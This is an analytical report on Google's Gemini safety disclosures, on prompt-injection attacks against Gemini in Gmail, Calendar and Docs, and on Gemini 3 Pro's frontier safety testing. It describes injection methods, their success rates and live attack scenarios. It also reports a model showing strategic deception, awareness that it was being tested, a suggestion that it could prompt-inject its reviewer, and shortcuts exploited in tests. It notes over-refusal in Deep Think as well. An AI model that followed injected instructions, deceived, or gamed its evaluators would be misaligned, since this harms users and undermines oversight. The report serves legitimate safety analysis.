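Google has made public only part of the last. The evidence so far fits a mixture of Bankston's two readings. Google probably finished its routine content and assurance tests before release but held back the write-up. It probably also ran at least some tests for severe risks later, because it thought the Gemini 2.0 results were enough to go ahead. Otherwise it is hard to explain why the May card refers to Gemini 2.0, since Google would not have needed the older tests if it already had complete results for the new model. This is an inference from one passage, and a dated log could overturn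 it.

Bankston also worried that Google's policy of one report per model family would keep outsiders from learning how versions trained further for a special purpose, such as coding, had performed. Google did publish separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it ran a full set of frontier tests only on Deep Think.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Google had made voluntary promises that bear on the delay. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing best. The reports were to cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where publication was responsible), the model's limits, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that asks developers to report publicly what their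 systems can do and where people should not use them.

The most specific promises are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risk.

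The April card was late and thin by the standard of the White House text. It is less clear whether the lateness broke the promise, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline. Google could argue that it had published everything it promised by 28 April, or by June. But a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and hundreds of millions of them had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before there was a report to read.

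Critics have their strongest case on the Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders. In April, Fortune asked Google whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes, and Google did not answer. Its card update of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. Google named them only in August, 157 days after release. It could have cited the exception for sensitive information, but the names do not seem to have been sensitive, since Google later gave them to a journalist.

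Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it in February 2025, the same delay as Google's, and issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 by late August 2025. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the documentation for seven companies' models. Google's model card had 17 pages, with eight on severe risks and about half a page on outside testing. Anthropic's for Claude 4 had 122 pages and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini had about 31, while Meta's for Llama 4 had 14, with only one on severe risks.

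Several companies were late with safety reports at the same time, so competition explains the delay at least as well as anything specific to Google's shared model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that the pressure to be first and fastest had grown. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not go into Search or Workspace on the first day, so Google did not have to coordinate a single launch date across all its products.

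### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

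The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever its label, and to give a timetable for safety reports on all future models. They also asked Google to name the government agencies and independent testers for each release and give the exact dates of their tests. Those dates would help decide between Bankston's two readings.

The letter's account of the documents is less careful. It says the model card came "a month later", when the gap was 22 days, and does not mention the expanded version of 28 April, which gave detailed results for four areas of severe risk. Its argument about labels is stronger. Google's reason for an experimental release was to collect feedback from a limited group before the production launch, and that reason stopped applying when the company gave the model to every user of its free app.

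Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including checks by the UK institute and other outside testers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, printed the same statement. The statement answers the charge that nobody outside Google had examined the model, but it does not address the lawmakers' complaints about when the examination took place and when the public heard of it.

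The British government had been milder. Clark (2025), a minister in the technology department, wrote in *Google*, a written answer to a parliamentary question on 7 July, that the government expected all signatories to honour the Seoul agreements and that the AI Security Institute was in regular discussion with the major developers. The commitments are voluntary, so the government could not have penalised a breach. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published the model card the same day, as Willison noted.

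### Safety scores for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash

Even when Google published its safety scores, they were hard to compare. In the April card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its content rules 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro when responding to images. In May, it scored the same March checkpoint with revised tests, and the improvement on images shrank to 0.8 points while the improvement on text grew from 3.6 points to 7.0. In the technical report, with the tests revised again and a later version of the model, image violations were 1.8 points higher than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google rightly warned each time that readers could not compare the new figures with the old, so an outsider cannot follow the model's safety from one document to the next.

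Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), updated on 26 June, compares the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with the model it replaced, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three automated content tests. The generally available version of 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash on all three, and worse than the 17 April preview. The technical report compares both Flash models with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the difference between those two results gives a second estimate of the change from 2.0 to 2.5.

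| Automated test | 2.5 Flash preview, from the card | 2.5 Flash final, from the card | 2.5 Flash, worked out from the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.1 | +8.7 | +4.5 |
| Several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | +8.9 |
| Images | +9.6 | +12.9 | +1.2 |

The figures are changes in violations relative to Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a plus sign means more violations. The last column assumes that Google used percentage points in both documents. The two estimates show a change in the same direction but differ greatly in its size. Neither document gives the starting rates, and a rise of 8.7 points from 2% would be proportionally much larger than the same rise from 30%.

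Google explained that it had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and to refuse fewer harmless requests. A model that refuses less will also answer more of the requests it should refuse. The scores fit this explanation. Flash gained 33.5 points on following instructions while staying safe, and its violations rose between April and June along with that score. Google's staff read the flagged answers and found that most were either false alarms or not "egregious". The real failures were mainly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had explicitly requested, often for fiction.

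Some of Google's other tests support the milder reading. The assurance team found 2.5 Flash about as safe as its predecessor, 2.0 Flash. In automated red-teaming, other Gemini models tried to provoke bad answers and drew dangerous content from 2.5 Flash in 26.9% of cases, compared with 25.2% for 2.0 Flash. But Google did not publish how many of the flagged answers were false alarms, and all the reviewers worked for Google.

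Despite the scores, Google put an updated preview of Flash into the Gemini app for everyone on 20 May and made the model generally available by late June. Google ran no new tests of Flash for severe risks. It relied on its tests of 2.5 Pro, reasoning that a less capable model was unlikely to reach a level that the stronger one had not. That reasoning is sound for knowledge of weapons or hacking, but it would not work for content rules, where the smaller model may have its own faults.

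### Deep Think, the model Google held back

Google took more time over Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro that considers several hypotheses before it answers. It presented the mode at I/O on 20 May. In its *Gemini 2.5* post that day, Google said it would take extra time for frontier safety tests and expert advice because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". Meanwhile, it would give access only to trusted testers.

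Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) appeared 73 days later, on 1 August, when Google released the model. This time Google ran the full set of tests instead of relying on tests of an earlier model, because Deep Think differed so much from the versions of 2.5 Pro it had already tested. For example, Deep Think scored 60.7% on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, against 31.6% for 2.5 Pro.

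In the tests, Deep Think showed enough knowledge of some stages of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to reach the alert threshold. Google could not yet tell whether it had also reached the critical level, at which it could significantly help a poorly equipped attacker cause mass casualties. Google released it anyway with added safeguards: blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse, and the power to limit or close abusive accounts. Testers attacked these safeguards, and Google argued in an internal safety case that they dealt with the risks it had identified.

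Deep Think was also more cautious than 2.5 Pro in ordinary use. Its rate of breaking Google's text rules was 16.3 points lower, but it scored 9.9 points lower on following instructions because it sometimes refused harmless requests. Google made the opposite trade-off with Flash, which followed instructions better but broke the rules more often.

Deep Think is the best public evidence from 2025 that Google would delay a Gemini release for safety tests, and the tests found a risk that needed new safeguards. But Deep Think was an optional mode for hard problems, so delaying it hurt Google much less than delaying its flagship would have. Google also did not say how it spent the 73 days, and some of them may have gone into making a slow and expensive model practical to run.

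## Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Calendar, and weaknesses shared between products

Google delayed Deep Think to check whether it could help someone build a weapon, but in Gmail, Docs and Calendar the more immediate danger comes from ordinary messages. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send text that Gemini will read in that person's inbox.

### From a paid add-on to a default feature

After Google renamed Duet AI in February 2024, companies could buy Gemini for Workspace as an add-on for $20 or $30 per user a month, according to *Google Workspace Plans See Price Hike* (Crouse, 2025). On 15 January 2025, Google (2025) announced that its Business and Enterprise plans would include Gemini. It stopped selling the add-on and raised the plans' prices. Google Cloud gave the example of a customer who had paid $32 per user for the Business Standard plan with the add-on and would now pay $14,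 $2 more than the plan had cost without Gemini. Companies that had never wanted Gemini also had to pay the higher prices. In February 2026, Google (2026) introduced a new add-on, AI Expanded Access, for customers who needed higher usage limits.

Drafting an email takes little more than the user's request, but Google's later features read a person's mail, files and calendar, and some also act there. Many reached consumers first, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app. Gemini Agent, released in November 2025 to American subscribers on the top consumer plan, can use Gmail and Calendar to complete multi-step tasks. Google designed it to ask before it sends an email or buys something. Personal Intelligence followed in January 2026, switched off by default and at first unavailable to business and education customers. In May Google introduced Daily Brief, which builds a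 morning digest from Gmail and Calendar, and Gemini Spark, an agent that works on tasks for the user.

In June, Google let Gemini in Drive, its file storage service, analyse emails as well as files, according to Tech Times' *Google Expands Gemini in Workspace With Deeper Gmail Integration* (2026). On 9 September, Google gave Gemini the same abilities in the side panel of every Workspace app, so users can start a task involving several apps from any of them, Li (2026) reports in *Google upgrades all Gemini side panels in Workspace*.

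Google (2026) announced on 10 November that it would extend two simpler features, summaries of long email threads and a basic drafting tool, to all Workspace users aged 18 or over. Both are on by default, though users can turn them off and administrators can disable Gemini in Gmail. Google did not say which Gemini version they use.

Google has mostly released these features on their own schedule. It announced Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live at its I/O conference in May 2026 but began rolling them out about 15 weeks later, according to *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (Li, 2026).

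### How a message can give Gemini orders

When a user asks Gemini to summarise an email, the model receives Google's instructions, the user's request and the email as one stream of text. It has learned to treat some of this text as commands and the rest as material to work on, but it sometimes confuses the two. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the material and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack doesn't require the user to do anything unusual, and the user may not notice it.

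The harm an attacker can do depends on what the product lets the model read and do. If Gemini can read only one public web page and write a summary, an attacker can at worst mislead the reader. If it can also read private mail, its input may contain secrets. If it can then send a message, open a link or change a calendar, an attacker may be able to steal those secrets or act in the user's name.

Ordinary safety training does little to stop a model from following injected instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that a model that never writes anything offensive could still follow one, because a request such as forwarding an email is acceptable when the user makes it. The researchers had attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that more capable models were not reliably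 harder to fool. Some that were better at following instructions were easier to attack.

### What adversarial training achieved

Shi and colleagues tested the model alone, without the safeguards that Google adds in its products. They invented thousands of conversations in which a user mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contained hidden instructions. An attack succeeded only if Gemini used one of its tools, such as the one for sending email, to pass the correct private details to the attacker.

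Three automated methods (TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search) wrote the hidden text and improved it by trial and error. The researchers tested the text on conversations that the methods had not seen. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of cases, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce.

Google then used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5. The researchers collected thousands of successful attacks, paired them with answers in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked, and added them to the model's training. They included the email tool and left out the calendar tool, to test whether the training would carry over to it. They then repeated the attacks on the new model, letting each method adapt to it.

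| Scenario and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. Their table shows that this is in percentage points, since the average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But a real attacker would choose the method that works best, and the highest success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar tool, which the training had left out.

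Gemini 2.5 looked much more resistant to attacks in a less demanding test. The researchers reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They warned that relying on this test alone would have led them to overrate Gemini 2.5. A company that saves time by rerunning the same attacks on every new model would make this mistake.

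### Why Google uses several layers

The researchers concluded that training is necessary but not enough. Nobody can list every possible attack in advance, and they had tested Gemini 2.5 with the same three methods that supplied its training examples, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often. They recommended defences at every level, from the model to the application around it and the computers it runs on.

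In one experiment, the researchers added a second layer of defence, a warning in the model's input telling it not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, the warning cut the success rate of TAP, the strongest attack, against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. Against TAP, the warning helped far more than the new training did. But such a warning would be awkward in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. The researchers also suspected that it suited their simple tests and might fail against attacks that use several steps.

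In June 2025, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five defences for both Workspace and the Gemini app:

- classifiers, or separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files;
- added reminders to keep to the user's task;
- removal of suspicious links and a block on images from outside addresses;
- requests for the user's confirmation before risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event;
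- notices telling users when Gemini has blocked something.

Google was still rolling out the classifiers at the time. The post also listed the training of Gemini 2.5 as a layer of protection. This suggests that the fix had reached Workspace within about 11 weeks of the first Gemini 2.5 release, though Google gave no date.

By April 2026 Google had made this a continuous process, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Staff record each newly found attack in one catalogue, generate variations and use them to retrain the classifiers and Gemini. They also simulate attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps, with and without each new defence. Gavish wrote that attacks now succeed less often but gave no rates, so outsiders cannot compare the finished products with the model alone, which Shi and colleagues tested.

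### Fourteen attacks on live assistants

The best-known outside study of these assistants, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and a version of Google Assistant that used Gemini, all of which people were using. The researchers placed instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, then made everyday requests to the assistant, such as asking about upcoming meetings. They attacked only their own accounts.

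The researchers rated each scenario by combining its worst likely harm with how easy it was to carry out, using a method adapted from a car industry security standard. They rated four as critical: streaming video of the user, opening the windows of the user's home, stealing emails, and a worm that could spread by email. They rated two more as very high risk, four as high, three as medium and one as low. Ten of the 14, or 71%, were therefore high or worse, although the paper reports 73%.

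The researchers rated 13 of the 14 attacks "very likely" because an attacker needed no special equipment and little more than the victim's email address. The ratings describe how easy the attacks were, not how often criminals used them.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to address them. In a statement dated 26 June, Google said it had internally tested and deployed to all users more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It called the attack techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working on Google products.

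The researchers estimated that their proposed defences would leave six of the risks at medium, four at low and four at very low. These defences included strict separation between the parts of the assistant that handle different apps. The researchers rescored the difficulty of each attack without repeating the attacks, so the lower ratings are a forecast and do not measure how well Google's fixes worked.

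### One fault in five products

If Gemini confuses instructions with data, every product that feeds it outside text may have the same weakness, and a fix to the model can reach all of those products too. Suppose a company has five products, each with a 10% chance of being released with a serious weakness. The chance that several have one at the same time depends on how much the products share.

| Where the weaknesses come from | At least one product affected | All five affected |
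|---|---|---|
| Separate models, independent faults | 41% | 0.001% |
| One shared model, all faults in the model | 10% | 10% |
| One shared model, with about half the risk from the model and half from each product | 28% | 5% |

If faults are independent, the chance that all five products escape is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one fails is 41%. The chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. In the last row, the model has a 5% chance of a fault that affects every product, and each product has a further 5.3% chance of its own fault, which keeps each product's total risk at 10%.

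The average number of products affected is 0.5 in every row. Sharing a model makes faults less frequent, but each one affects more products. Over ten rounds of releases, the company would expect to repair one fault in a shared model, compared with five in separate models. Shared testing could also lower the 10% chance of a fault. But an attacker who finds a fault in a shared model may be able to use it against all five products, and a customer who relies on all of them would have no unaffected product to switch to.

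Computer scientists call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers ranking job applicants can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgment. This happens because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. The result concerns competing employers, so it applies only loosely to one company's products.

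*Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, is closer to Google's case. It measured how often several systems failed the same people, compared with what chance would predict. Systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Sharing a large general model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted it to each task. Google adapts Gemini for some products, so the last row of the table is probably more realistic than the second.

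The first row is too optimistic about prompt injection. Models from different companies also confuse instructions with data, because they learn in similar ways. Google could use a different model in each Workspace app and still have the weakness in all of them, though an attacker might need to write a different message for each.

### Which faults lay in the model

The reported cases divide unevenly between Gemini and the software around it.

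| Reported weakness | Fault in the model | Fault in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the tests by Shi and colleagues | Yes, since they tested the model alone | None tested |
| The 14 scenarios of Nassi and colleagues | Yes, Gemini followed the instructions | Tools that acted without enough checks |
| Notifications on Android, June 2026 | Probably the same confusion | Gemini could read text from other apps |
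| Dialogflow CX, patched by June 2026 | No | Excessive permissions in a shared system |

The Android case suggests that the model's weakness has persisted. More than a year after Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that attackers could use notifications to make Gemini act on their behalf. Google's earlier fixes had concentrated on the same kind of attack in emails, files and calendar invitations.

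In the study by Nassi and colleagues, Gemini's confusion made the attacks possible, but the product's permissions largely determined how much harm they could do. The researchers demonstrated all four critical scenarios in the mobile app, which could open other apps and control home devices. The two scenarios they demonstrated only in the web app were rated low and medium. The researchers chose which scenarios to show, so this does not prove the web app was safer, but it is consistent with how the attacks worked. The fixes Google listed in its statement were also mostly checks around the model.

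The fault in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud platform for building chatbots, came from shared infrastructure rather than from how a model reads text, so a better Gemini model would not have prevented it. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), the security company Varonis found that someone with basic permissions could add malicious code, steal credentials and read chat logs. All the chatbots in a customer's project ran in one environment, so an attacker who controlled one could take over the others. Google patched the fault between April and June 2026.

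Google's own defences create a similar dependence. Gavish described a central "Policy Engine" that holds the rules on confirmations, links and which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Engineers can change a rule there faster than they can retrain a model, but a mistaken rule could presumably spread just as fast.

The features Google added in September 2026 make product-level testing harder. If Gemini can read in any of six apps and act in any of the six, testers have 36 combinations to check, instead of one for each of six separate assistants. The email summaries Google switched on for all adult Workspace users in November carry less risk because they only display text. But a summary could still pass on a scammer's message in Google's own interface, and Nassi and colleagues rated phishing through Gemini a very high risk.

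## Gemini 3, released in Search, the app and Google Cloud on the same day

Google releases most Workspace features on their own timetables, but it released Gemini 3 Pro, its new flagship model, in Search, the Gemini app, its developer tools and Google Cloud on the same day, 18 November 2025. Pichai wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Google had never before put a new Gemini model into Search on "day one". When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months earlier, only developers and paying app users got it on the first day, and Google did not publish a safety report with it.

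Earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach Google's most used products, according to Reuters' *Google launches Gemini 3, embeds AI model into search immediately*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told reporters that Gemini had "set quite a new pace" in both releasing models and getting them to people. Google had commercial reasons to hurry. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 less than a week before, and Reuters wrote that investors who were worried about an AI bubble were looking for products that made money.

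### How much of Google got the model that day

| Product | Who had Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Everyone | |
| AI Mode in Search | American subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans, if they chose it from a menu | Automatic use for hard questions from 26 November; later, subscribers in nearly 120 countries and territories |
| AI Overviews in Search | Nobody | Some complex questions from subscribers around 20 January 2026; Gemini 3 as the worldwide default on 27 January |
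| AI Studio and the Gemini API | Developers | Replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro on 9 March 2026 |
| Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise | Business customers | |
| Antigravity, a new coding tool | Developers | |
| Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode | Safety testers only | Promised to Ultra subscribers within weeks |

The model was a preview, and its launch in Search was small. Subscribers had to select "Thinking" in AI Mode to use it (Reid, 2025, *Google Search with Gemini 3*). Eight days later, Google began sending difficult AI Mode questions to Gemini 3 Pro automatically. In *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025), Search Engine Roundtable first called this the real launch date, then acknowledged that Google had probably been referring to the manual option when it announced the earlier launch.

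Reid had also promised automatic selection for AI Overviews "in the coming weeks", and it arrived about nine weeks later. When Gemini 3 became the default there in January, Google also let mobile users move straight from an overview in ordinary search results into an AI Mode conversation, 9to5Google (2026) reported.

The first day-one launch of a new model in Search made the headlines, but the app gave far more people access to Gemini 3. The app had more than 650 million monthly users, and all of them could use Gemini 3 Pro immediately. AI Mode had over 75 million daily users, according to PPC Land, but only American subscribers could use the new model there.

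Google released Gemini 3 in Search more cautiously than it had released AI Overviews in May 2024, when that feature expanded from volunteers to hundreds of millions of people within a week. Gemini 3 went first to paying subscribers who selected the model themselves, and reached the much larger audience of AI Overviews ten weeks later.

Google gave safety as its reason for holding back Deep Think, as it had with the 2.5 version. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in the launch post that they were taking extra time for safety evaluations and comments from testers. Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added to the model card that Deep Think's safety test results were consistent with those of Gemini 3 Pro.

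### Preparing several products for one date

A product team that launches on the same day as the model has to build on an early checkpoint, estimate how many chips the traffic will need, and check which of its choices still work on the final version. Google disclosed a little about how the Search team did this. One new feature let Gemini 3 design the page as well as write the answer, so a question about mortgages might produce a working loan calculator. In a Google podcast reported by PPC Land on 18 December, Robby Stein, who leads the Search product, recalled that early on "every page looks different". Rhiannon Bell, who leads Search design, said the designers stopped drawing finished layouts and instead wrote instructions for the model, such as which information should be most prominent.

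Stein said older models needed extra training to do things like draw a graph when an answer contained numbers, but Gemini 3 could follow a written instruction. This matters for a shared launch date because instructions can be changed quickly without altering the model. If Search relies more on instructions and less on training, the model in AI Mode should be closer to the one Google DeepMind tested. However, Stein was talking about page design, and Google may still train a version of Gemini for other parts of Search.

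Some of the checking was unfinished at launch. A month later, Bell said her team was "actively working right now" on how to evaluate Gemini's designs, and was considering using one copy of the model to evaluate pages made by another. A faulty loan calculator could do more harm than an ugly page, and no Google employee sees it before the user does, because Gemini writes the program in response to that person's question.

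In *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025), Kavukcuoglu said that Google's teams were so synchronised that when work on the model ended, they were "ready to release something together". This describes a parallel schedule, which can leave product teams little time with the final checkpoint. Briefly's *Inside the making of Gemini 3*, a short digest of a press report, dates development from May to November and says that much of the later training went into preparing the model for products. Google has not said when each product team received its first or last checkpoint.

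In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said Google invests in a lot of testing, but "there's nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users". Reid defended AI Overviews in much the same way in 2024. In both cases, a release to a few million people would have turned up most of the strange requests.

### The model card that came out early

On launch morning Google posted the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) on its public storage server, then took it down. An archived copy is timestamped 13:16 in central Europe, almost four hours before the first news reports of the launch. By then developers were sharing the card on X, according to *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025). The programmer Tim Kellogg copied out the benchmark scores in *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) after the original link stopped working.

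BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) noted that the scores included GPT-5.1, then only days old, so Google must have finished that part of the card in the last week. The leaked and official versions have the same safety results but word one of them differently. The manipulation results "did not near alert thresholds" in the leaked card and do "not reach" them in the official one. Google kept the stronger wording in the body of its longer safety report, so the edit probably does not reflect a worse result.

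In Google's automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro broke the content rules for text 10.4 percentage points less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did slightly worse across several languages (0.2 points) and worse on images (3.1 points). Google's reviewers read the flagged answers and found that these regressions were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious", much as they had for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google had changed the tests again, so these scores are not comparable with those in older model cards.

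Specialists outside the development team also attacked the model by hand and found no egregious problems, and the model met Google's launch thresholds for child safety. Google said the main remaining risks were that users could still talk the model out of its safeguards, though less easily than with 2.5 Pro, and that its behaviour might get worse over a long conversation. Neither the card nor the longer report gives separate safety results for AI Mode or the Gemini app.

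### Severe risks, measured against Google's thresholds

The longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers the dangers that Google's framework treats as most serious. Google ran its full set of early warning tests on Gemini 3 Pro, whereas for 2.5 Pro it had relied partly on tests of Gemini 2.0.

| Area | Main result | Alert threshold | Critical level | Version Google tested |
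|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate answers, generally too incomplete to help a poorly equipped attacker much | Not reached | Not reached | Similar earlier version, with limited checks on the final one |
| Cyber attacks | 11 of 12 hard tasks solved, but none of 13 complete attacks | Reached | Not reached | Final |
| Manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards, with no significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached | Final |
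| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5, still well short of the threshold | Not reached | Not reached | Final |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 awareness tasks and 1 of 4 stealth tasks solved | Not stated | Not reached | Similar earlier version |

**Cyber attacks.** Google's older benchmark sets single tasks, such as writing an attack on a known software flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, against six for Gemini 2.5 models. Google gave it 75 attempts at each task and counted one success as a solution, which is a sensible way to measure what a patient attacker could achieve with the model. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on only 3% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of solving the task (1 − 0.97^75). Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools and longer time limits than older models, which may explain some of the improvement.

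With the old benchmark nearly saturated, Google based its conclusion on a new one made up of 13 complete multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Google called these results preliminary and did not publish how far the model got. A model that completes nine stages out of ten gets the same zero as one that fails at the first, so outsiders cannot tell from the score how close Gemini 3 Pro came to the critical level.

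Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for biological and other weapons in August. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning, and about the same on a test of fixing problems in virology experiments, but it did not reach the threshold because Google had changed it. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, published eight weeks before the launch, puts more weight on how much extra harm a model would cause in the real world and less on what the model knows.

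There is a good case for changing the threshold. Google's experts found that the model mostly saved people time by collecting public information, and that its answers usually lacked the detail a novice would need. Its nuclear answers were accurate and actionable but contained little that was not already on the web. Still, Google did not publish what Gemini 3 Pro would have scored under the old threshold, which would have let readers separate the change in the model from the change in the threshold. Google kept its weapons safeguards in place as a precaution.

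Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using language models with novices who had only the internet. Unlike a written test, such a trial can measure whether people can carry out good advice in the lab. But the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3, and Google did not report the results.

To test Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in Britain. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot told to persuade them, and the rest read flashcards with arguments about the topic. Google then measured whether they changed their opinion, signed a petition or offered to donate. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards, but not significantly more than 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than 2.5 Pro, even without being told to persuade, but Google gave no figures for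 this.

Google published the persuasion results as odds ratios, the largest around 3.5. A ratio of that size could mean the model raised the share of people who changed their minds from 1% to about 3%, or from 30% to 60%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside Google can tell how large the increase was.

### Outside testers and the version they saw

In the safety report, Google refers to most of its outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". It names four in the launch post, the same four it named for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doesn't say which tests each one ran. None of Google's documents gives the dates of their work.

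The outside testers largely agreed with Google. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second lowest of four grades. Others sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. But testers who gave the model chances to gain something by lying found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding what it did.

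All of this outside testing was done on an earlier version of the model. Google compared that version with the final one on general capability tests and found no material change. That is reasonable evidence about weapons knowledge, because a model that has not become more capable is unlikely to have learned to build a bomb. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because late training can change how often a model lies without making it more capable. The released version could be more or less deceptive than the one the testers saw.

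The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had each run their final biological safety tests on the version they released. Its comparison covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3. Google tested the released version of Gemini 3 Pro in some areas, including cyber attacks, but for weapons it only ran spot checks on that version. The shared launch date may have left no time for a full second round of tests, but nothing public shows that this was the reason.

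Tests are also less informative to Google when the model recognises them. In some transcripts Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was probably in an artificial environment, and in one it raised the possibility that its reviewer was a language model "that I can prompt-inject". Google looked for cases where the model had deliberately performed badly to avoid attention and found none. It then approved the launch through what it called its internal decision-making processes, but did not name the body responsible or give the date.

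### What the critics said, and what had improved

In *Gemini 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Google's safety report "highly frustrating to read" because it left out so many numbers. He objected to the missing persuasion rates, the new cyber benchmark that outsiders could not inspect, and the lack of results on how well the safeguards worked. In two of the 11 hard cyber tasks, Gemini 3 Pro used a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted both as solved because the model could probably have managed without the shortcut. Mowshowitz thought that exploiting a flaw in the test made the model more worrying, and that the report missed this.

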